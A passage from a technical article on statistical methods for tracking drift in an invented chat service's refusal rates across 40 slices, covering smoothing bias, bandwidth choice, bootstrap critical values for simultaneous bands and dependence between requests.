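where $m''(t)$ is the curvature and $\mu_2$, the integral of $u^2K(u)$, is 0.2 for the Epanechnikov kernel. A larger bandwidth increases this bias and reduces the random error. Karmakar and colleagues derive the bandwidth that minimises the total squared error, which shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/5}$. At that bandwidth the squared bias, averaged over the period, is a quarter of the variance, so the bias is typically half a standard error. More data does not help, because the bias and the standard error shrink together. A pointwise 95% interval with a bias of half a standard error has a coverage of about 92%, and a simultaneous band does worse because it must also cover the places where the curve bends most.

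The usual remedy is undersmoothing, which means choosing a bandwidth smaller than the most accurate one, so that the bias is negligible compared with the standard error. In the example of the three-week climb, halving the bandwidth to 0.05 raises coverage at the peak from 64% to 91% and makes the interval 44% wider. For sieves, undersmoothing means using more functions. Ding and Zhou require the approximation error to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

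Karmakar and colleagues instead combine two estimates to cancel the bias:

$$\tilde m(t) = 2\,\hat m_{b/\sqrt2}(t) - \hat m_b(t).$$

Because the bias is proportional to $b^2$, the estimate with bandwidth $b/\sqrt2$ has half the bias of the estimate with bandwidth $b$, so doubling the first and subtracting the second cancels the bias. This makes the standard error about 47% larger with the Epanechnikov kernel. At the peak in the example, coverage rises to about 93%. A little bias remains because the formula assumes a smooth curve and this peak is sharp.

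Smoothing adds no bias when the curve is constant. If $m(t) = m$ throughout, the expected estimate is exactly $\sum_i w_i(t)\,m = m$, because the weights sum to one. This holds for every bandwidth and at every time, including the ends of the period. Smoothing bias therefore cannot cause a false alarm in a test of constancy, even if other slices are drifting. Too large a bandwidth only makes the test less likely to detect short changes.

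A band meant to contain a moving curve has no such protection, and a tolerance test has only part of it. Away from the ends, the local linear estimate is an average with positive weights, so its expected value cannot exceed the highest true value in the window. If the true curve stays within a fixed tolerance zone, smoothing will not push it out, but smoothing can bring a real violation back inside. With a tolerance of 0.8 points, for example, the peak at 4% is a violation, but the estimate there centres on a deviation of just under 0.7. The claim most at risk of error is therefore that a slice stayed within its tolerance. Sieves and the bias-corrected estimate use some negative weights, so they can also overshoot and cause false tolerance alarms.

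### The most recent weeks

A monitor is mainly used to detect what is happening now, but smoothing works worst at the present because there are no later data to average with. Karmakar and colleagues prove their main result only for times between $b$ and $1-b$. With a bandwidth of $b = 0.1$, this excludes the first and last 2.6 weeks of the chat service's record. Karmakar and colleagues extend the bootstrap to the whole period because their simulations of volatility models use bandwidths up to 0.55, for which the range is empty.

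The extended band is much wider near the ends. With an Epanechnikov kernel and constant noise, their formula makes the band about 45 times as wide at the last moment as in the middle. Most of this widening comes from applying one bound to errors on different scales. Dividing the error at each time by its own standard error, as in the bands described earlier, avoids most of it. They also warn that their bias correction may not work near the ends.

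The local linear method works unchanged at the end of the record. It fits its line to the half of the window that has data, which makes the kernel one-sided. *Real time estimation in local polynomial regression, with application to trend-cycle analysis* (Proietti and Luati, 2008) shows that this is equivalent to forecasting the missing future along the fitted line and then smoothing as usual, so the estimate is partly an extrapolation. In the estimate for the last moment, refusals more than about ten days old have negative weight, because a high refusal rate then suggests that the rate has fallen since.

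The local constant estimate is simpler. It drops the missing part of the window and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. It is less noisy but lags when the curve is rising or falling. The table compares the two estimates for the chat service with $b = 0.1$, a 3% refusal rate and independent requests.

| Time before the end of the record | Standard error, local linear | Standard error, local constant | Average lag of local constant |
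|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 weeks or more | 0.18 points | 0.18 points | none |
| 1.3 weeks | 0.22 points | 0.21 points | 2.3 days |
| 4.5 days | 0.31 points | 0.23 points | 4.4 days |
| None (last moment) | 0.50 points | 0.26 points | 6.8 days |

At the end of the record, the local linear estimate is noisier than the average of the latest week, even though it uses 5,200 requests instead of 2,000. The local constant estimate has the smaller mean squared error there unless the refusal rate is changing by more than about 0.44 points a week. It is also unbiased when the curve is constant, so it is the better choice there for a test of constancy.

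Economists face the same problem when judging whether a downturn has begun. Proietti and Luati smoothed monthly figures for new housing construction in the United States, which peaked at the end of 2005 and then fell steeply. The estimates available at the time were rough, suggested many false turning points, and changed substantially as later data arrived. A local linear filter spanning 13 observations gives the newest observation a weight of 0.59 at the end of the record, compared with 0.14 for the central observation in the middle. Once one more observation arrives, that weight of 0.59 falls to 0.30. Proietti and Luati accept some bias to reduce the variance. *A new set of asymmetric filters for tracking the short-term trend* (2015) likewise finds that removing the bias at the end greatly increases the variance.

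Waiting nine days therefore cuts the chat service's standard error for any given moment from 0.50 points to 0.22. The team should expect the last 2.6 weeks of every curve to change as data arrive, and should keep the values on which it based each alarm.

Ding and Zhou criticise kernel methods for their behaviour at the boundary, and in the Hong Kong hospital data their sieve bands were narrower than earlier ones, especially near the ends. The size of the gain depends on the functions used. With $c$ Legendre polynomials, a standard family suited to least squares, the chat service's standard error at the end of the half-year is $c$ times 0.075 points. Six polynomials give 0.45 points there, barely better than the kernel's 0.50, though they give only 0.14 in the middle. Three polynomials give 0.22 at the end, but a team can rely on them only if it is confident that a parabola describes the whole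 half-year. Doubling the number of polynomials doubles the standard error at the end, while halving a kernel's bandwidth raises it by only 41%.

Sines and cosines (a Fourier basis) have the same standard error at all times, which seems to avoid the problem, but they force the fitted curve to end where it began. If the refusal rate rises in a straight line from 3.0% to 3.6%, the fitted curve centres on 3.3% at both ends, however many functions the team uses. Ding and Zhou recommend wavelets, which are short wave-like functions, but the version in their supplement also joins the end of the period to the beginning. Two of the three test curves in their main simulations return to their starting values. They report good coverage for the third curve even with a Fourier basis, although it doesn't return to its starting value, and this is hard to reconcile with a bias that never disappears. Legendre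 polynomials are safer for monitoring drift.

### Requests, hours or days

The index $t_i = i/n$ counts observations, not hours. If each observation is a request, a week with twice the usual traffic takes up twice as much of the horizontal axis, and a fixed bandwidth covers fewer days during that week. A team that wants to track drift in calendar time should use each request's timestamp or combine the requests into equal time intervals.

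Combining scores by day loses almost no precision. The chat service scores about 286 requests per slice per day, so a daily refusal rate has a standard error of 1.0 point. Smoothing 182 daily rates with $b = 0.1$ gives the same standard error, 0.18 points, as smoothing 52,000 individual scores, and it reduces the data for the 40 slices from about two million numbers to 7,280. If the number of requests varies from day to day, the team should weight each day by its count so that days with few requests don't influence the curve as much as days with many.

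Hourly values are possible but would leave many cells empty, since a slice has about 12 scored requests an hour and one refusal every three hours. Weekly values are too coarse for this bandwidth, because the window at the end of the record would contain only three of them, and the local linear method would extrapolate a line from those.

For very sparse data, it may be better not to combine at all. *Simultaneous nonparametric regression analysis of sparse longitudinal data* (Cao, Liu and Zhou, 2018) uses local linear smoothing for simultaneous inference when each subject is observed only at a few irregular times, as individual users often are in a request log.

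### Choosing the bandwidth before an alarm

Karmakar and colleagues choose the bandwidth by cross-validation. For each candidate bandwidth, they predict every observation from the others, and they keep the bandwidth with the smallest total prediction error. They recommend leaving the ends of the period out of that total, so the chosen bandwidth suits the middle of the record rather than the recent weeks. When a slice does not drift, its curve is flat and the best bandwidth is as large as possible, so cross-validation tends to choose one that would hide a short change later.

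Ding and Zhou choose the number of functions by fitting the early part of the record and forecasting the last $3\log_2 n$ observations. The result depends heavily on the time unit. With 52,000 individual requests, the test set is the last 46, which contain one or two refusals, too few to tell a good fit from a bad one. With 182 days, the test set is the last 22, which is a reasonable amount of data but also the period in which new drift would appear.

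For a monitor, it is simpler to choose one bandwidth based on the shortest change the team wants to detect, check it on an earlier half-year, and then fix it for all slices. The worst time to change the bandwidth is just after an alarm, because widening it until the alarm disappears may average away a real fault. Narrowing it until a suspicious slice triggers an alarm raises the false-alarm rate, as does choosing slices after seeing the results.

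Armstrong and Kolesár (2014), in *A Simple Adjustment for Bandwidth Snooping*, measure how much choosing among bandwidths can lower a confidence interval's coverage when a curve is estimated at a single point from independent data. If an analyst is free to pick any bandwidth between some value and three times that value, a nominal 95% interval can have a true coverage of only about 80% with a kernel that weights the whole window equally, or about 91% with a triangular kernel. Even an honest search for the best bandwidth has this effect. Their correction replaces 1.96 with a larger critical value, usually between 2.2 and 2.8. This value grows very slowly as the range of bandwidths widens, so a team that corrects for its search can cover a broad range with intervals only slightly wider than a narrow range would require.

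Those critical values apply to one point on one curve, so the chat service cannot use them for 40 curves over half a year. It can still validly examine several bandwidths in two ways. It can raise an alarm only if the bands at all the bandwidths show drift, which needs no correction but misses more real changes. Or it can announce two bandwidths in advance, say 0.05 and 0.1, and treat the results as 80 curves instead of 40. The two estimates for a slice use much of the same data and have a correlation of about 0.84, so the extra curves should widen the band only a little if the critical value accounts for that correlation.

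## Computing one critical value for all the curves

After fixing its slices and bandwidth, a team still needs to compute the critical value. It must be large enough for the bands around all 40 smoothed refusal rates to hold simultaneously at all times, but no larger, because wider bands make real drift harder to detect.

### The largest standardised error

All 40 bands hold exactly when the largest standardised error,

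$$Z_{\max} = \max_{s,\,t}\, \frac{|\hat p_s(t) - p_s(t)|}{\mathrm{se}_s(t)},$$

is at most $c$. For a simultaneous 95% band, $c$ is therefore the 95th percentile of $Z_{\max}$.

Dividing by the standard error matters when slices differ in size. Suppose one of the 40 slices has only 200 scored requests a week. With a bandwidth of 0.1, its smoothed rate has a standard error of 0.58 percentage points, compared with 0.18 for the others. If the team used raw errors and gave all bands the same width, this slice would nearly always have the largest error, and every band would extend about 1.7 points on each side. With standardised errors, only the small slice gets a wide band.

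The team can't compute $Z_{\max}$ because it doesn't know the true curves, and even if it did, half a year of traffic would give only one value. It has to work out the distribution of $Z_{\max}$ from how the errors vary together. Two estimates for the same slice one day apart use almost the same requests, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.996. The correlation is 0.85 for estimates a week apart and zero at 5.2 weeks, when the windows no longer overlap. Errors in different slices are correlated if the slices share requests, or if an event such as a news story affects many slices on the same day. Stronger correlations tend to make $Z_{\max}$ smaller, because when errors are nearly identical, including more of them adds little to the probability that at least one is large.

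### A Gaussian field in place of the real errors

A Gaussian field is a set of random values, here one for each slice and time, with a joint normal distribution. If the means are all zero, the covariances determine that distribution, including how large the field's largest value tends to be. The errors in estimated refusal rates are approximately normal by the central limit theorem, because each estimate averages thousands of scores, each 0 or 1.

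The classical version of that theorem covers only a fixed number of averages as the sample grows, so it is not enough here. If the team reads its curves once a day and leaves out the first and last 2.6 weeks, where the smoothing window is incomplete, it has 145 readings per slice, or $N = 5{,}800$ in total. Small departures from normality in each reading could add up to a large error in the distribution of the maximum.

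*Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato, 2012) proved that the replacement works even when $N$ is much larger than the number of observations $n$. If the observations are independent and bounded, the distribution of the largest average approaches that of its Gaussian counterpart as long as $(\log N)^7/n$ shrinks to zero fast enough. The averages may be correlated in any way.

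The maximum is hard to handle in the proof because it has corners, where a tiny change in the data switches which average is largest. The proof therefore replaces it with a smooth approximation, $\beta^{-1}\log\sum_j e^{\beta z_j}$, which exceeds the true maximum by at most $(\log N)/\beta$. It then gradually swaps the real observations for Gaussian ones. Both have the same means and covariances, so only third-order differences remain, and these shrink as $n$ grows. Finally, the maximum of Gaussian variables is unlikely to fall in any particular narrow interval, so a small error in the maximum causes only a small error in the probability that it exceeds $c$.

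The error bound in this first result shrank like $n^{-1/8}$. *Central Limit Theorems and Bootstrap in High Dimensions* (2014) improved the rate to $n^{-1/6}$, which seemed close to the best possible at the time. *Notes on the dimension dependence in high-dimensional central limit theorems for hyperrectangles* (Koike, 2019) then weakened the condition on $N$, and weakened it further for averages that share a common factor. *Nearly optimal central limit theorem and bootstrap approximations in high dimensions* (2020) reached almost $n^{-1/2}$, which is the rate for a single average.

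| Result | What $n$ must greatly exceed | Value for $N = 5{,}800$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chernozhukov and colleagues | $(\log N)^7$ | 3.7 million |
| Koike | $(\log N)^5$ | 49,000 |
| Koike, with a common factor | $(\log N)^3$ | 650 |
| *Nearly optimal central limit theorem* | $(\log N)^3$ | 650 |

The chat service has 52,000 scored requests per slice, so it is far from meeting the original condition but seems to meet the newest one easily. However, the 2020 bound assumes that no average is almost determined by the others, and readings with a correlation of 0.996 come close to violating this assumption. The bound also contains an extra factor of $\log n$. Even if its unknown constant is 1, the bound is about 1.2 for the chat service, which is uninformative because a difference between two probabilities can never exceed 1. The theory therefore guarantees accuracy only for very large samples, and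 a team has to use simulation to check the method's accuracy at its own sample size.

These results also need data without extreme values. *Robust Max Statistics for High-Dimensional Inference*, by Liu and Lopes, reviews earlier proofs and simulations in which the approximation fails for heavy-tailed data. Refusal scores are safe because they are bounded. Response time or cost per request may not be, since a few values can be thousands of times the typical one. Liu and Lopes's remedy includes capping extreme values before averaging.

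### The extreme-value formula

There is an older way to find the critical value without any simulation. The maximum of a long stationary Gaussian process, suitably rescaled, approaches an extreme-value distribution, whose percentiles have a simple formula. For one smoothed curve that is $T$ bandwidths long, with the Epanechnikov kernel, the 95% critical value is

$$c = \sqrt{2\log T} + \frac{x + \log\!\big(\sqrt{2.5}/2\pi\big)}{\sqrt{2\log T}}, \qquad x = -\log\!\big(-\tfrac12\log 0.95\big) \approx 3.66.$$

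Excluding its ends, the chat service's record is 8 bandwidths long, and the formula gives a critical value of 3.16. A more accurate calculation, described below, gives 2.98. Using 3.16 makes the band wider than necessary, with a false alarm chance of about 2.9% instead of the intended 5%.

A longer record hardly helps. For the false-alarm rate to reach even 4.5%, the record would have to span about 236,000 bandwidths, which is nearly 12,000 years at 2.6 weeks per bandwidth. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that the error of the extreme-value approximation can shrink only logarithmically with the sample size, whereas the error of the Gaussian approximation shrinks like a power of the sample size. Zhang and Cheng (2014), in *Bootstrapping High Dimensional Time Series*, give the extreme-value approximation's slow convergence as a reason to use a bootstrap.

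The formula does better for 40 independent curves, giving 4.07 where the more accurate value is 4.02. But it cannot account for correlated slices, because it restricts how the errors may depend on each other.

### Ding and Zhou's algorithm

Ding and Zhou also derive a formula for the critical value, but it contains quantities that depend on the unknown covariances. In practice they simulate the Gaussian field instead. Their Algorithm 1 covers functions of time and a covariate. For a curve that depends on time alone, fitted with the basis functions $\phi(t)$, it works as follows:

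1. Fit the curve and keep the residuals $\hat\varepsilon_i = Y_i - \hat m(t_i)$.
2. Choose a block length $m$ and add up successive residuals, $S_i = \hat\varepsilon_i + \dots + \hat\varepsilon_{i+m}$. These sums preserve the dependence between neighbouring observations.
3. Draw independent standard normal numbers $R_i$, the multipliers, and compute
$$\Xi = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(n-m)\,m}} \sum_{i=1}^{n-m} R_i\, S_i\, \phi(t_i).$$
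4. Turn $\Xi$ into a simulated error curve with the same least-squares formula that produced the estimate, $\hat T(t) = \phi(t)^\top (W^\top W/n)^{-1}\,\Xi$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. At each point of a fine grid, compute the standard deviation $\hat h(t)$ of the simulated errors.
6. Draw, say, 1,000 simulated curves and record the largest value of $|\hat T(t)|/\hat h(t)$ on the grid for each.
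7. Sort the 1,000 maxima. The 950th is the critical value $\hat c$, and the band is $\hat m(t) \pm \hat c\,\hat h(t)/\sqrt n$.

With a covariate, the grid has two dimensions, and Ding and Zhou suggest about 2,000 points along each.

Multiplying residuals by random numbers produces realistic errors because the products vary about as much as the scores do. The simplest case has independent requests and no blocks. With a refusal rate of 3%, a refused request has a residual of 0.97 and an answered one has a residual of −0.03. Multiplying a residual by a standard normal number gives a normal variable with mean zero and variance equal to the squared residual. The average squared residual is $0.03 \times 0.97$, which is the variance of the scores. If scores become more variable later in the record, the residuals and simulated errors there are also larger, so the team doesn't need a separate model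 of the noise.

Once the data are fixed, only the normal multipliers are random, so each simulated curve is exactly Gaussian. The algorithm therefore approximates the real errors as Gaussian and replaces their true covariances with estimates. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the error from using estimated covariances depends mainly on the largest error in any single covariance estimate.

Using a finite number of simulated curves adds further error. With 1,000 maxima, the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% band has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 4% or 6%. With 10,000, the standard error falls to 0.2 points.

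### The same multipliers for every slice

To extend the method to 40 slices, the team uses the same multiplier for every slice on the same day. Let $\hat e_{s,d}$ be the residual of slice $s$ on day $d$, that is, the day's refusal rate minus the smoothed curve, and let $w_d(t)$ be the weight that the kernel smoother gives to day $d$ when it estimates the curve at time $t$. If days are independent, the simulated error is

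$$e^*_s(t) = \sum_{d=1}^{182} w_d(t)\,\hat e_{s,d}\,R_d.$$

The multiplier $R_d$ has no index for the slice. Given the data, the covariance between the simulated errors of slices $s$ and $r$ is therefore

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(e^*_s(t),\, e^*_r(u)\big) = \sum_{d=1}^{182} w_d(t)\,w_d(u)\,\hat e_{s,d}\,\hat e_{r,d}.$$

If two slices tend to have high refusal rates on the same days, most of the products $\hat e_{s,d}\,\hat e_{r,d}$ are positive, and the simulated errors are positively correlated too. Using separate multipliers for each slice would make the covariance between their simulated errors zero, regardless of the data.

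As before, the team divides each simulated error by its standard deviation, takes the largest absolute value over all 5,800 combinations of slice and day, and repeats this 10,000 times. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the critical value for every slice. The team never has to construct the full covariance matrix for the 5,800 readings, which would have 16.8 million distinct entries. Each repetition needs 182 random numbers and about a million multiplications, so the whole computation should take seconds on a laptop.

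Shared multipliers also help when something affects the whole service for a day. Suppose events such as news stories randomly shift the refusal rate in all slices together, and these daily shifts vary as much as the sampling error of a daily rate, about 1 point. The true standard error of the smoothed curve is then 0.26 points, but the usual formula for a proportion still gives 0.18. A band set at 4.02 standard errors using the formula would extend only 2.85 true standard errors, and a single slice would raise a false alarm about 7% of the time. The bootstrap widens the bands because it estimates standard errors from the residuals, which contain the daily shifts. Because the slices share multipliers, it also accounts for the correlation of 0.5 that the shifts create between them.

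Because the errors are standardised, metrics in different units can share one critical value. If the team tracks five metrics on each slice, it has 200 curves. The critical value then rises to about 4.41 if all the curves are independent, which is about 10% higher than for the refusal rate alone.

### What the theorems cover

Ding and Zhou prove that their band is valid for one regression function at a time, but their theorem doesn't give the probability that the bands for 40 slices all hold at once. A team that wants to rely only on this theorem can run the algorithm separately for each slice at a level of 0.05/40, or 0.125%, which is a Bonferroni correction across slices but not across time. If the slices are independent, this barely widens the bands, since the critical value is 4.03 instead of 4.02. But the percentile is much further out in the tail, where the Gaussian approximation is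 less reliable, and estimating it takes far more than 1,000 simulated curves.

Several other results support the joint version, though none matches the chat service exactly. Zhang and Cheng study the averages of many series observed together. They divide the record into blocks and give each block one multiplier, which all the series share. Their theory allows far more series than observations, but it requires the series to be stationary. It also covers only one average per series, whereas a monitor needs a curve that changes over time.

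*Simultaneous Inference for Time Series Functional Linear Regression* (Cui and Zhou, 2022) uses a single multiplier bootstrap to produce a joint band for several coefficient functions, again for stationary series. The band remains valid in large samples even if the standard deviations used to set its width are wrong. If a team uses a standard error that is half the correct size for one slice, dividing that slice's simulated errors by it makes them twice as large as they should be, and the critical value rises to compensate. The other slices get wider bands than they need, but the error rate is still right. This protection fails if the simulated errors themselves are too small, as they can be when the block length is too short.

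*Simultaneous inference for monotone and smoothly time varying functions* (Luo and Wu, 2023) comes closer to the dashboard problem. It constructs one joint band for many trends, such as the temperatures at different weather stations, and allows the noise to change over time, even abruptly. The trends share their random multipliers, just as the slices do, although the algorithm is written differently. For each time, it draws a normal random vector with one entry per trend, using an estimated covariance matrix that is the outer product of a vector of block sums with itself. This is equivalent to multiplying the vector of block sums by one standard normal random number.

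Luo and Wu's result does not directly cover drift monitoring, because they assume every trend always rises at a rate above some positive minimum, and the null hypothesis of a drift monitor is a flat curve. They need the assumption because they rearrange each estimated curve to make it increasing. Drift monitoring doesn't require that step, so the result probably holds without the assumption, but Luo and Wu do not prove it. They also require that no trend's noise is a combination of the noise in the others. A dashboard that shows a slice together with all its parts breaks this condition. Finally, they require that the number of trends grow only slowly with the length of the record, and 40 trends is a lot for 182 days.

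### When the classical bootstrap fails

The best theoretical support for flat curves comes from *Confidence surfaces for the mean of locally stationary functional time series* (Dette and Wu, 2022), which deals with data where each day's observation is a whole function. Its example is the volatility implied by S&P 500 option prices, as a function of the strike price relative to the index, on 647 trading days. The band around the average function forms a surface over time and strike price. No surface that stays constant over time fits inside the band, so Dette and Wu conclude that the average function changed.

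Dette and Wu found that the usual proof fails for kernel smoothing. That proof uses a vector for each day, listing the day's contribution to the estimate at every time. A day contributes only to estimates whose window includes it, so most entries are zero, and the standard Gaussian approximations do not apply to such vectors. Dette and Wu remove the zeros by regrouping the data so that the first vector contains the first day of every window, the second contains the second day of every window, and so on.

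The regrouping creates a problem because it puts the same day in many vectors. The tenth day of one window is the ninth day of the next. The classical bootstrap draws one multiplier per vector, so it would multiply the same day's residual by different random numbers in neighbouring estimates. Simulated estimates a day apart would then be almost uncorrelated, although their real correlation is 0.996. For the chat service, this would raise the critical value from 4.02 towards 4.45, the value for 5,800 unrelated readings.

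The modified bootstrap assigns each multiplier to a day and uses it for that day in every vector. The formula for $e^*_s(t)$ above already does this, since $R_d$ multiplies day $d$ wherever it occurs, so a team that writes its simulation this way avoids the problem without regrouping. Dette and Wu also replace each block sum with the difference between the sums of the block's first and second halves. If the smoother has left some slow trend in the residuals, the two halves contain nearly equal amounts of it, and most of it cancels.

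Dette and Wu's Gaussian approximation covers the maximum over time and over a large number of coordinates. It doesn't require the trends to rise or neighbouring coordinates to resemble each other, so the coordinates can be 40 slices with flat curves. They write out the bootstrap's extension to two functions observed together and say that it can be proved, but they omit the details. The results also require dependence between days to fade quickly, and they cover only the part of the record where the smoothing window is complete.

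### Checking the critical value by hand

A team can check its simulation against a formula. Ding and Zhou obtain theirs by treating the standardised error as a surface and measuring the volume of a tube around it. For a single curve over time, the surface shrinks to a line, and the formula becomes

$$\alpha \approx \frac{\kappa}{\pi}\, e^{-c^2/2} + 2\big(1 - \Phi(c)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that the band misses the curve somewhere and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The second term is the chance that the error already exceeds $c$ standard errors at the start. The first is the expected number of times that it crosses that limit later on. The number $\kappa$ measures how much the standardised error fluctuates in total: it is the standard deviation of the error's rate of change, added up over the period. For independent requests and the Epanechnikov kernel,

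$$\kappa = \frac{0.8}{b}\sqrt{\frac{\int K'(u)^2\,du}{\int K(u)^2\,du}} = \frac{0.8}{0.1}\sqrt{\frac{1.5}{0.6}} \approx 12.65.$$

The factor 0.8 is the share of the record that remains after removing 2.6 weeks at each end.

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the critical value for one curve is $c \approx 2.98$, compared with 1.96 for a pointwise interval. For 40 independent slices, each band may miss its curve with probability $1 - 0.95^{1/40}$, or 0.128%, which gives $c \approx 4.02$. At a refusal rate of 3%, the standard error is 0.183 percentage points, so each band extends $4.02 \times 0.183 \approx 0.74$ percentage points to each side. If the simulation returns a value well above 4.02, the most likely cause is a programming mistake, such as drawing new multipliers for each time point. A lower value can be correct if the slices are correlated.

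The critical value isn't very sensitive to the bandwidth. Halving the bandwidth to 0.05 more than doubles $\kappa$, but raises the critical value only to about 4.2. The half-width grows to 1.09 points, almost entirely because the standard error is 41% larger.

### When the band beats Bonferroni

The Bonferroni correction can be applied to the same smoothed curves. Its critical value depends on how often the team reads them, whereas the band covers every moment with a single critical value. The table compares the two for the interior of the record, with independent requests.

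| Method | Critical value | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise interval | 1.96 | 0.36 points |
| Band, one slice | 2.98 | 0.55 points |
| Band, 40 independent slices | 4.02 | 0.74 points |
| Bonferroni, 40 slices read weekly | 4.01 | 0.74 points |
| Bonferroni, 40 slices read daily | 4.45 | 0.82 points |
| Bonferroni, 40 slices read hourly | 5.09 | 0.93 points |

With weekly readings, the band has no advantage over Bonferroni. At a critical value near 4, each smoothed curve is about as likely to exceed that value by chance as at least one of 22 independent readings, and a weekly schedule has 21 readings in the interior. Even if the team ran the bootstrap on the weekly readings alone, the critical value would fall only to a little above 3.9. A team that looks at its curves once a week can use Bonferroni and skip the bootstrap, provided it trusts its standard errors.

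With daily readings, Bonferroni treats the 145 readings per slice as unrelated, and its intervals are about 11% wider than the band. The team would have to score about 22% more requests to make them as narrow as the band. With hourly readings, the intervals are 27% wider.

Correlation between slices can also lower the critical value, but only strong correlation lowers it much. If every pair of slices had a correlation of 0.5, the critical value would fall only from 4.02 to roughly 3.95. At a correlation of 0.9, it would be roughly 3.5. If the 40 slices formed eight groups of five identical slices, it would be 3.60, and the half-width would be 0.66 points. Shared requests rarely produce correlations as high as 0.9. If a tenth of the requests in the Spanish slice are medical, and a tenth of those in the medical slice are Spanish, the two estimates have a correlation of only about 0.1. Near-duplicate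 slices, or one metric computed with two similar judges, are more likely to reach 0.9.

Most of the improvement over the original dashboard comes from smoothing. The smoothed band's critical value is 4.02, nearly the same as the 4.07 used for the Bonferroni intervals around the unsmoothed weekly rates. But those intervals have a half-width of 1.55 points, and the smoothed band's is less than half that.

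These figures leave out the most recent 2.6 weeks, which matter most for monitoring. To include them in the bootstrap, the team only has to use the smoother's weights for the end of the record in the formula for $e^*_s(t)$. With the local constant estimate, covering the whole half-year raises $\kappa$ to about 15.2 and the critical value to 4.07. The larger standard error at the end of the record widens the band more than the higher critical value does. At the final time point, the band extends about 1.05 percentage points to each side, so a refusal rate that has just risen from 3% to 4% will probably not trigger an alarm until more data arrive.

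## Allowing for dependence between requests

The smoothed band's standard error of 0.18 percentage points is correct only if the scored requests are independent. Real requests come in groups. One person sends many of them, an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) produces a string of linked records, and a news event prompts thousands of people to ask similar questions. If the requests in a group tend to be refused or answered together, 2,000 of them carry less information than 2,000 unrelated requests, and a band calculated as if they were unrelated is too narrow.

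Agents make the problem worse because most of their requests don't come from a person. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, studied four Microsoft 365 services. In Deep Research, which answers a question through repeated searches, one user message triggers 9.38 model calls on average. A team that scored 2,000 of these calls, including every call in each run, would have data on only about 213 user messages.

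### Long-run variance

Suppose the team works with the daily refusal rates of one slice, and let $\gamma(k)$ be the covariance between two rates that are $k$ days apart. The variance of an average over many days $n$ is about $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{LR}}/n$, where

$$\sigma^2_{\mathrm{LR}} = \sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty} \gamma(k) = \gamma(0) + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma(k)$$

is the long-run variance. If days are independent, only $\gamma(0)$, the ordinary variance of a daily rate, remains. In a locally stationary series the long-run variance may itself change slowly over time.

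If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.5 and halves with each further day, the long-run variance is

$$\gamma(0)\,\big(1 + 2\,(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots)\big) = 3\,\gamma(0),$$

three times what independence implies. Much weaker dependence does the same damage if it lasts. A correlation of only 0.1 that persists for ten days also gives a factor of three, since $1 + 2 \times 10 \times 0.1 = 3$. The team could easily overlook it, because a correlation estimated from 182 days has a standard error of about 0.07.

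If dependence triples the variance of the smoothed curve in the invented chat service, the true standard error is 1.73 times as large as the team thinks. The critical value of 4.02 is then equivalent to only 2.32. The formula used earlier to check the critical value gives an expected 0.29 crossings of the band's edge per slice in half a year, or about 12 false crossings over 40 slices. A team that compares its curves with a known baseline of 3% would get an alarm from each. Correcting the standard error removes these alarms, but it widens the band from 0.74 to about 1.28 points on each side. With the wider band, the team will usually miss a lasting rise from 3% to 4%, which the narrower band would usually reveal.

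### How quickly dependence must fade

The long-run variance is finite only if the covariances fade fast enough. Ding and Zhou express this through the physical dependence measure. They treat the noise at each time as the output of a system, $\varepsilon_i = D(t_i, \mathcal F_i)$, whose inputs $\mathcal F_i = (\dots, \eta_{i-1}, \eta_i)$ are independent random shocks from the present and the past. The measure is the typical change in today's output when a fresh random draw replaces the shock from $k$ steps ago:

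$$\delta(k,q) = \sup_t \big\| D(t,\mathcal F_0) - D(t,\mathcal F_{0,k}) \big\|_q, \qquad \|X\|_q = \big(E|X|^q\big)^{1/q}.$$

Here $\mathcal F_{0,k}$ is the same history with that one shock replaced, and $q > 2$. Ding and Zhou require $\delta(k,q) \le C k^{-\tau}$ for some constant $C$ and some $\tau > 1$, so a shock's influence must fade faster than $1/k$.

The limit is at $1/k$ because the total effect must stay bounded. If a news story's influence on the refusal rate faded like $1/k$, its total effect over 182 days would be 5.8 times its effect on the first day, and the total would grow without limit as the record got longer. If it faded like $1/k^2$, the total would never exceed 1.65 times the first day's effect. Dependence that halves every day, as in the example above, easily meets the condition.

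Returning users fit the condition less well. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months and found that their habits barely changed. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as changes within individual users. Someone who asks borderline questions in week 2 probably still does in week 20, so their requests remain dependent for as long as they use the service.

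The timing of such users' activity matters for drift. Suppose the model always refuses one account more often than others. If that account is active at a steady rate for the whole half-year, it raises the whole curve by the same amount, so the curve looks no less flat. If it is active for only six weeks, it raises the curve for those six weeks, which looks just like drift.

### What block sums capture

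The bootstrap described earlier can add up the residuals of successive days before multiplying them by a random number. To see why this captures dependence, take a block of two days with residuals $e_1$ and $e_2$. If each day has its own multiplier, the variance of the simulated error is $e_1^2 + e_2^2$. If the days share one, it is

$$(e_1 + e_2)^2 = e_1^2 + e_2^2 + 2e_1e_2,$$

and the last term, averaged over many blocks, estimates the covariance between neighbouring days. A block of $m$ days includes the covariances for all pairs up to $m-1$ days apart.

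Blocks that are too short can make a band's coverage fall far below its nominal level. In a simulation by Zhang and Cheng with 500 correlated series, 120 time points and an autocorrelation of 0.5, a nominal 90% band contained all the true means in only 62.9% of runs when the blocks had length 4. With length 20, coverage rose to 88.0%. But longer blocks do not always improve coverage. In another of their designs, it peaked at 82.2% with length 12 and fell slightly to 81.0% with length 20.

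The theoretically best block length $m$ balances two errors. A short block misses covariances, which causes an error proportional to $1/m$. A long block leaves fewer separate blocks to average over, which causes a random error proportional to $\sqrt{m/n}$. The two errors are of the same order when $m$ is proportional to $n^{1/3}$, the rate that Ding and Zhou give.

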